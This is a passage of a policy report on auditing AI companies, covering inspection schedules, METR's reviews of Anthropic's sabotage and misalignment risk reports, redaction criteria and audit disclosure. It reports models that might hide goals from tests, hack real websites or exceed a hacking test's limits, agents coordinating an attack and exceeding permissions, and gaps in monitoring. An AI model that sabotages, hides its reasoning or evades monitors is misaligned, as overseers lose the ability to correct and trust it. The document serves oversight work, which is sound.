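Gandhi and colleagues estimate that unpredictable timing would save as many lives as 10% more inspections, and leave regulators with only 2.7% less information about the homes. These estimates come from a model, as nobody has tried the change. But *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with fish sellers, also found that people exploit a predictable schedule. Inspectors were enforcing a ban on selling hake, and vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide the fish when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other schedule. Frequent visits helped them learn the pattern.

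Random timing leaves some long gaps between visits, which lets lapses last longer on average. If an auditor had a one-in-12 chance of visiting each month, visits would still average one a year. But if each visit had a 70% chance of catching a lapse, one that began at a random time would last nearly 17 months on average, compared with 11 under a fixed annual schedule. Surprise visits therefore work better as an addition to the regular audit than as a replacement.

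Theory also supports a mixture of random and predictable inspections. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, show that random inspections are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as most safety controls are meant to, and that predictable ones are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs.

Announced inspections can also be useful. The Canadian Trucking Alliance's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* reports that large trucking firms improve before an announced campaign and that the improvement lasts for weeks afterwards. Some small operators just stay off the road. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* found that surprise visits to Dutch nursing homes revealed no more risks than announced ones. The surprise visits gave a better picture of the care itself, while announced visits were better for assessing the organisation.

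At an AI company, surprise audits matter most for work that leaves no reliable record. Staff can take more care over a safety review if they know an auditor will be watching, but advance notice doesn't help them improve past access logs, provided nobody can edit the logs. Auditors making surprise visits would need security clearance in advance, since a company can't admit people it hasn't vetted. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could announce the date of an audit but keep its topic secret until that morning, when they ask for a particular team's records.

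### A schedule for one large developer

A developer that releases a major model every two months could combine the methods like this:

| Timing | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| Every year | The board, the power to stop a release, whistleblower channels, security, and a fresh search for models and routes missing from the company's own list |
| Triggered | A significantly more capable model, in public or wide internal use; a serious incident, here or at a competitor; a weakened safeguard or framework |
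| Continuous | Whether filters and logging cover all traffic, whether approval came before use, and who can change the settings |
| Unannounced, about twice a year | One or two controls, chosen by the auditor, with same-day access to staff and records |

The annual review could also serve as the audit that Illinois will require from 2028. When auditing a release, the auditor should start before the launch date, because a six-week review that begins on launch day would end too late to prevent a bad launch.

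Incidents at competitors should also trigger audits because they reveal problems that a company hasn't thought to look for. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Adding surprise visits to the annual review would shorten the delay before a lapse in governance is found. Suppose the annual review has a 70% chance of finding a persistent lapse and each surprise visit has a 30% chance. With an average of two surprise visits a year, at random times, the expected delay falls from 11 months to about seven.

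Continuous monitoring might have caught the contractor gap within days if it had compared the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filters checked, because the difference was large. Monitoring only the filters' logs would have missed the gap, since the unfiltered conversations weren't in them. If nobody has built a program to compare the two counts, the annual search for missing routes gives the auditor a second chance to find such a gap. A review triggered by a new release could easily have missed the contractor gap by testing only the public service.

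The schedule also has to be one that the available auditors can carry out. As a rough guess, the annual review might take six auditors ten weeks, and each of four triggered reviews might take three auditors six weeks. Two week-long surprise visits by a pair of auditors, plus one person working 46 weeks a year on the monitoring, would bring the total to 182 person-weeks. That is about four full-time auditors for one company, or 24 for six companies. Doing the annual review quarterly instead would roughly double the 24 to 47, more than METR's entire staff. METR examined four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but that was a single study, not year-round auditing.

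The company's own staff have limited time too. Every audit requires interviews, document requests and legal checks, and too many audits can cause what Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue". Homewood and colleagues recommend annual reviews even in their most ambitious package, because more frequent ones may not be worth the burden. Reviews triggered by an incident are especially disruptive because auditors want to interview the people who are fixing the problem. The auditor can secure the logs on the first day and leave most interviews until the danger is under control.

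## What outside reviews of AI companies have reported and withheld

METR has written most of the detailed outside reviews published so far, and most of them concern Anthropic. Usually Anthropic first writes a report arguing that some risk from its models is low. METR then reads it, asks for more evidence and says publicly whether it agrees. This process is closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review.

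### The pilot review of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by quietly spoiling safety research or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later take on, and released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

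METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28. A small team read unredacted drafts of the risk report, the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's tests, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

METR couldn't check everything itself, so it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that METR's conclusions might depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. Another was that METR could see the model's full written reasoning and not just a summary. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, since they were well placed to spot a false one. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

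In one of those answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them but stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Because METR asked for details rather than just filing the completed checklist, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

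METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak reassurance because if a quarter of the relevant staff knew of a problem, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would still have a 75% chance of missing it. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

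METR graded Anthropic's main claims on whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous, and said whether it agreed with each one. It also graded its own objections by severity:

- A **minor issue** is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.
- A **significant issue** creates real doubt about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion.
- A **critical issue** is likely to affect the main conclusion.

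METR's published review listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones, down from 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier draft. Anthropic had evidently fixed much of what METR criticised, but readers of the final version can't see most of the original faults.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue unintended goals without reasoning about them in writing, which Anthropic's tests might not have detected. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

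### Claude Opus 4.6, and answers given in private

The next review was much quicker. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was dated February 11, 2026, and Anthropic shared it with METR that day. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR finished an updated review the next day. METR published both versions of its review, so this time readers could see what changed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the revised version, Anthropic's changes removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

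METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found no critical issues. But it had two major objections. It suspected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also thought that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do.

Much of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The original answers were in another Anthropic document, but readers would have had to know to look there.

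Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and some of these answers changed METR's grades. For instance, METR had objected that Anthropic reported that the model was refusing less often to help with AI safety research, but did not investigate why. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR marked the issue as resolved by private correspondence. Readers learned that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

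In other cases METR could disclose more. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments to find any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of the unscanned environments by hand. METR reported all this and lowered its rating of the issue from significant to minor.

In one of its private answers to METR, Anthropic admitted that an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

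### Four criteria for judging redactions

In both reviews, METR used the same four criteria to judge what Anthropic had removed from its public report:

| Criterion | Question | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small technical passages, each marked in the text | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Largely, though METR would have reworded one reason |
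| Balance | Is the company's interest in secrecy reasonably weighed against the public's interest in knowing? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Two kinds of detail affected METR's assessment | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

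Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. These small corrections show readers that someone outside the company compared each label with the redacted text.

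In 2025, METR used the increase in effective computing power for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 to judge how capable the models could be. It agreed that Anthropic should keep these details secret but recommended a public summary. Anthropic then disclosed that it had shared the details with METR, so readers could tell that METR's agreement rested partly on information they couldn't see.

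METR's materiality criterion, as worded, covers only redactions that bear on its disagreements with the company. A redacted passage that persuaded METR to agree could matter just as much to a reader. METR did report such information in 2025, although the wording of its criterion didn't require it.

A larger gap is that the criteria apply only to text Anthropic removed from its report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave METR in private messages. If a company leaves an awkward fact out of its report and tells the reviewer about it on Slack, there is no redaction to mark or judge. The omission need not be deliberate, since nobody can put every answer into a report. Reviewers who want to cover this gap would have to list the private answers that changed their minds.

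Anthropic could also redact METR's own review of the Opus 4.6 report or veto its publication. It made very little use of these powers. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

### Agreeing for different reasons

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might start operating without authorisation. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information from any of the four companies had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement spares readers from guessing whether the redacted information would have reversed the result.

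In May, METR published a more critical review of a different Anthropic argument. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the evidence was inadequate because Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

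METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. In March, METR had similarly said that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to use such evidence for a model already on sale, but an auditor who has to reach a view before release won't have it.

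The February section contained no redactions for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a private supplement. The supplement included the survey questions and some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research.

The difference between METR's reasons and Anthropic's was clearest in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. The review was relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and the three reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

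The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and to the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

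How long a low risk rating will hold depends on the reason for it. Strong safeguards that keep the risk low may also contain a somewhat better model, but if the risk is low only because the model lacks ability, the rating could be out of date when the next model arrives. A reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic both rated the risk as low couldn't tell how long that rating was likely to hold.

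Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. However, the internal risk report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this from the review, but not how serious the examples were.

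### The November assessment of research speed

METR had much better access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

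METR published the results on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

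The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

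A reader with only the index might therefore reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR had seen more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the index was METR's only evidence.

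Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a published guide to faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But a company would also want to remove such information for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

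METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Between the table and notes in the text, it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it warned that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Such a table helps readers match evidence to conclusions. Suppose a reviewer concludes that a company's research will keep accelerating, and the table shows that the reviewer could discuss past benchmark scores but not the company's forecasts. Readers then know that the published scores support the claim that research has accelerated, but that they have to take the prediction that it will continue largely on trust.

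The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But another expert might have interpreted it differently, which is a reason to want more people to see it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR was implying that its case was stronger than it was allowed to publish. He especially regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, because METR said it saw none that would stop progress from accelerating further. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. Most people will have seen only the headline figure, which AP (2026) reported as Anthropic developing its AI around twice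 as fast as a year earlier.

### A difference that no redaction mark showed

The exact speed matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

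In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unpublished text was less definite. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

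The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, which is less than two, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was. When a confident sentence replaces an uncertain one, readers get no warning that something is missing, as they would from a black bar or a footnote. Only a reviewer who reads both versions can catch the change, so comparing their wording is as important as checking the redactions.

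In its other November review, METR acknowledged that Anthropic's July models might already have passed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the published figures that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

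### Other reviewers, and the missing compliance audit

Government institutes have also published findings, mostly about how models behave. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published that analysis in October alongside an independent one by the institute, so readers could compare the two accounts. But the institute had designed the test and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, so it was partly investigating its own decisions.

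Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in how companies monitor their own AI agents, as Claims Journal reported in *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three hacking incidents it disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, staff found a set that the search had missed, apparently by accident, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

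Other organisations may add to the record soon, including Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI, and SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic.

None of the reviews described here is a full audit of procedural compliance. Anthropic's promised yearly review would come closer, but the company does not have to publish it.

The published reviews cover compliance only in places. In 2025, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its safety framework in ways related to sabotage, but staff may have broken rules without anyone reporting it. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that Jurkovic and colleagues assessed includes a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. They worked from the report alone, so they could not check whether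 anyone had followed the procedure.

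## Deciding what the audit report discloses

Outside reviewers of AI companies have so far worded each conclusion to suit the case, which makes their results hard to compare. Financial auditors use four standard forms of opinion, and AI auditors could use them too.

### Four forms of conclusion

- An **unqualified** conclusion means that the company met the criteria in every material respect.
- A **qualified** conclusion means that it met them except in a stated area.
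- An **adverse** conclusion means that it did not meet them.
- A **refusal to conclude**, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide.

If a fault isn't material, the conclusion stays unqualified, and the auditor can deal with the fault in a recommendation. If it is material, the form depends on how much of the audit it affects:

| Problem | It affects one area | It undermines the whole conclusion |
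|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a failure | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified | Refusal to conclude |

The auditor who checked 40 release sign-offs found one with the wrong date and one for an untested model. Only the untested release is material. If one manager broke a rule that everyone else had to follow, a qualified conclusion would probably be right. If the auditor learned that any manager could skip the test, an adverse conclusion would be more accurate, even though the auditor still found only one untested release in 40.

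Financial auditors often start from a number, such as 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, below which an error is unlikely to matter. AI auditors have no such number, but they can ask what a failure could have caused. The PCAOB's standard on financial controls judges weaknesses this way, so a weakness can be material before any error has reached the accounts. Under the same standard, a single material weakness leads to an adverse opinion. AI auditors would be unwise to copy that rule, because most companies might then get adverse conclusions and readers couldn't tell which companies were worst.

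A single conclusion for a whole company can also hide doubts about part of its case. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. In May, METR accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions but found the evidence for it inadequate. An auditor using the standard forms could give an unqualified conclusion on the level of risk and an adverse one on the company's evidence.

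An auditor who refuses to reach a conclusion should say so publicly. Otherwise, a company that expects an adverse conclusion can deny the auditor its logs, and outsiders will never know that an audit began. For its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR wanted to keep good working relationships, and stricter terms might have attracted fewer companies. Allowing silent withdrawal was a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but customers who rely on audits need to know when one ends without a conclusion.

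A company may have a good reason to deny access, such as a privacy law. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, whether because the auditor lacked resources, the company denied access or the risk did not apply. Readers can then judge whether the company was hiding something.

### What the auditor can nearly always publish

A public audit report can nearly always include the audit's scope, exclusions, assurance level, access terms, conflicts of interest and conclusions. These mostly describe the audit rather than the safeguards, so they give an attacker little help. Readers need all of them. Without the scope and exclusions, a customer might assume that a clean conclusion covers a model the auditor never saw. The assurance level and access terms show how much evidence the auditor had and whether the company could block publication. If the auditor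 has a conflict of interest, readers may want to discount a favourable conclusion.

Some details of the scope can still be sensitive. For example, a list of the systems examined might reveal an unannounced model, so the auditor could write "one unreleased model" instead of naming it. Brundage and colleagues accept that the details of an audit's scope will often be unsuitable for publication, but they want the public to know who carried out the audit, when, why and how.

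This information can be brief. Jurkovic and colleagues used two short statements at the top of their October review to explain what they had seen and what power Anthropic had over publication.

### What needs separate treatment

Other information could do harm if the auditor simply published it, but the public can usually be given something in its place:

| Information | Harm from publishing it | What the public can read instead | How long to withhold it |
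|---|---|---|---|
| Detection thresholds | If a monitor flags downloads above 10 gigabytes, a thief can take nine at a time | Whether the monitor caught the auditor's test cases | While the threshold is in use |
| Unrepaired gaps | Somebody could exploit the gap before the company closes it | That a material weakness exists, and when details will follow | Until the repair or a fixed deadline |
| Details of record selection | Staff could tidy only the files they expect the auditor to choose | The sample size and whether the choice was random | While the auditor still uses the method |
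| Hazardous technical knowledge | It could help someone build a weapon | The kind of test and the general result | Indefinitely |
| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy them | A range, or a comparison with an earlier model | Until they lose their commercial value |
| Informants' identities | Managers might punish them, and other staff would stop talking | What the auditor learned, in words that don't point to one person | Indefinitely, even from the board |

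Brundage and colleagues warn that in biosecurity, even an auditor's test questions and answer keys may contain information too hazardous to publish widely. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model might then pass the test without being safe. The Next Web reported that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data after a mechanism meant to exclude them repeatedly failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors add distinctive text, called "canary" data, to their tests so that they can later check whether a model has trained on them.

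Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge, because a company can also want to remove the same passage to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic's (2025) sensible test for its pilot sabotage report was to remove commercially sensitive text only where publication would reveal more than any public benefit justified. Anthropic applied the test itself, but asked METR and an internal review team to comment on the results.

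To protect an informant, the auditor may have to leave out more than a name. "An engineer on the monitoring team" could identify someone if the team has only three members. The auditor can often avoid the problem by confirming the informant's account in the logs and citing those instead.

Rewriting a passage in general terms is often better than deleting it. Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to check the August risk report for omissions and excessive redactions, and gave it access to internal documents and Slack channels. According to The Next Web, the model criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, one of the most informative about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but published the report without that incident. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but an outside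 auditor could also ask whether each deleted passage could be published in general terms.

### From no disclosure to a detailed report

Homewood and colleagues set out four options for a company that has commissioned a compliance review:

| What the company discloses | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Staff and managers may be more open with the reviewer, and attackers don't learn that the reviewer holds secrets | Outsiders get no assurance |
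| A statement that the review took place, perhaps with the overall result | The company gets some credit with little risk to security | Readers can't judge the findings, and the company has less reason to fix faults |
| A summary report | Outsiders get more assurance, and other companies can learn from it | The company may leave out the worst findings |
| A detailed report with planned repairs | The company has a strong incentive to comply | Readers may suspect the redactions, and internal approval may be slow |

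A company can disclose more to some audiences than to others. Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages. In the minimal package, the company announces the review and decides whether to reveal the result. In the more ambitious one, it publishes the overall result and gives a summary privately to business customers, industry bodies and government. In the comprehensive package, it publishes the summary and gives those groups a fuller version under confidentiality agreements.

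None of these packages includes publishing the detailed report. The Illinois law goes further than the most ambitious of them, because companies will have to publish a redacted copy of the report. A company that redacts heavily might still leave readers with little more than a summary.

Brundage and colleagues also propose different versions for different readers:

- **The board and relevant executives** get the full report, since they can order repairs and need to know exactly what is wrong.
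- **Regulators** get the full report in some cases, and other relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one.
- **Other employees** could also get a lightly redacted version.
- **The public** gets a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

Employees may spot mistakes in the report, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues suggest that employees sign non-disclosure agreements, which would make leaks less likely but might stop an employee from reporting a misleading public summary. The agreement should therefore let employees raise concerns with the auditor and the regulator.

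### Attesting that a summary is fair

If the company writes the public summary, Brundage and colleagues want the summary to include the auditor's attestation that it is fair. Before attesting, the auditor could check that the summary includes every material finding in the full report and that none of its statements is more favourable or more certain than the full report.

Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The unpublished text that Brinsa quotes was less certain, so the statement would probably have failed the second check. An auditor who checked only for false statements would not have flagged it.

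Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the summary instead, as often happens in finance. The company could then no longer choose the wording, but the reviewer may be reluctant to offend it. In its account of the four-company pilot, METR wrote that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but customers choosing between two companies might have found a comparison very useful.

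METR often includes a short statement about redactions in its reports, which partly serves as an attestation. For example, two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

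Such a statement depends on what the reviewer considers important. In the four-company pilot, METR gave a similar assurance even though companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR said it had noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

A general description of everything removed would be more informative. Sato, who works at METR, gave one in a forum comment about another METR report. The redacted material included details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. With such a description, a reader who thinks the reasoning extracts were important knows to ask for them.

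### A worked example

A hypothetical company monitors the AI agents that its staff use. On April 6, an engineer tells the auditor that the data team's agents have not been monitored since March 2, when a settings change removed them from the monitor's list. These agents account for about 12% of all agent sessions. A manager received an automatic warning on March 9 and did nothing. The company repairs the fault on April 20, seven weeks after it began.

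The company then searches the stored records of the 40,000 sessions that the monitor missed. Its software flags 60 of them, and staff find two minor cases of agents exceeding their permissions. The auditor reads 299 of the other sessions, chosen at random, and finds no problems.

The auditor's conclusion on monitoring would probably be qualified, since the monitor covered the other 88% of sessions. The written finding could look like this:

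| Reader | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The monitor has not covered the data team's agents since March 2, because a settings change removed them from its list. A manager received a warning on March 9 and did not act. The company should stop these agents from changing code until the monitor covers them again. | The monitor missed 40,000 sessions between March 2 and April 20. The company has put the agents back on the list and added an alarm for any fall in coverage beyond a stated level. The repair passed the auditor's tests. Managers should have to pass on such warnings within a day. |
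| Regulator | Monitoring has missed about 12% of internal agent sessions since March 2. A manager received a warning on March 9 and did not act. The company has restricted the agents and expects to finish the repair by April 20. Officials can read the technical details at its offices. | The board's full text, with the results of the auditor's tests and the search of stored records. |
| Public | The auditor found a material weakness in the monitoring of internal AI agents. A manager had received a warning and had not acted. The company has restricted the agents during the repair. The auditor has withheld the length and extent of the failure, which affect how serious it is, and will publish them within 30 days of the repair or by July 5, whichever is earlier. | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents did not run from March 2 to April 20, because of a settings change. It missed about 12%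 of sessions. A manager received a warning after a week and did not act. The repair passed the auditor's tests. A search of the missed sessions found two minor breaches of permission. The auditor's sample can't rule out problems in up to 1% of the rest, or about 400 sessions. |

The company wants to cut five details from the public version. The auditor can test each cut against METR's four criteria, taking materiality to mean whether the detail would change a reader's view of the finding:

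| Proposed cut | Scope | Justification | Balance | Materiality | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team and the settings change | One sentence | Good: an insider could use the unmonitored agents | Favours secrecy until the repair | Low | Withhold until the repair, then publish the cause but not the team |
| The start date and the 12% | Two figures | Fair: the date could lead an insider to the settings change | Close | High: five weeks is much worse than one day | Withhold until the repair, and say that the figures matter |
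| The manager's failure to act | One sentence | None: it doesn't help an attacker | Favours publication | High | Publish in both versions |
| The level that triggers the new alarm | One number | Good: an insider could stay just within it | Favours secrecy | Low, because the auditor tested the alarm | Withhold while the alarm is in use |
| The engineer's name | One name | Good: the manager might retaliate | Favours secrecy | Low | Withhold from every reader, including the board |

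The regulator's version also leaves out technical details until the repair is made. This is easy to justify because officials can read them at the company's offices, so the omission only limits the number of copies.

After the repair, the company might prefer the public version to stop after the two minor breaches. That version would be accurate, but the auditor shouldn't attest that it is fair. Finding no problems in a random sample of 299 sessions gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the other sessions, or about 400 of nearly 40,000, contain one.

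Publishing anything before the repair carries some risk, because a dishonest employee who reads about a weakness might try to find it. The company in the example reduces this risk by restricting the agents first. Since the repair takes only two weeks, the auditor could also hold back the whole report until April 20 and publish one version. The two-stage approach is more useful when a repair will take months.

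The auditor would also need to think more carefully about publishing the exact dates if the fault had stopped the company from keeping records, because a dishonest employee could use the dates to learn which actions had left no trace. The auditor could instead publish how long the failure lasted without saying when it began.

### How long publication can wait

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and sets a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

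In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. In the worked example, the public version before the repair does much the same. Its deadline of July 5 is 90 days after the auditor learned of the gap. If the gap were still open then, the auditor could publish how long it had lasted and why the company hadn't closed it, while withholding its location.

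Audit findings differ from software flaws in ways that mostly favour faster publication. Millions of users may have to install a software fix, but an AI company can usually repair its monitoring centrally, so there is less reason to wait 30 days after the fix before publishing. Some findings, such as that a board ignores bad news, don't help attackers at all. The company might need a year to change that, but keeping it secret in the meantime would protect only the directors.

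Security researchers can usually publish without the maker's consent, but an auditor's freedom to publish depends on the contract. The contract should therefore specify the deadline for publication and who can extend it. The Illinois law does not appear to require companies to restore a redacted passage once the danger has passed.

Anthropic closed a gap in its bioweapon filters on its contractors' platforms in April 2026, but the public did not learn of it until August 14. Anthropic needed some of that time to search about 133 million exchanges for misuse. According to The Next Web, a model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests.

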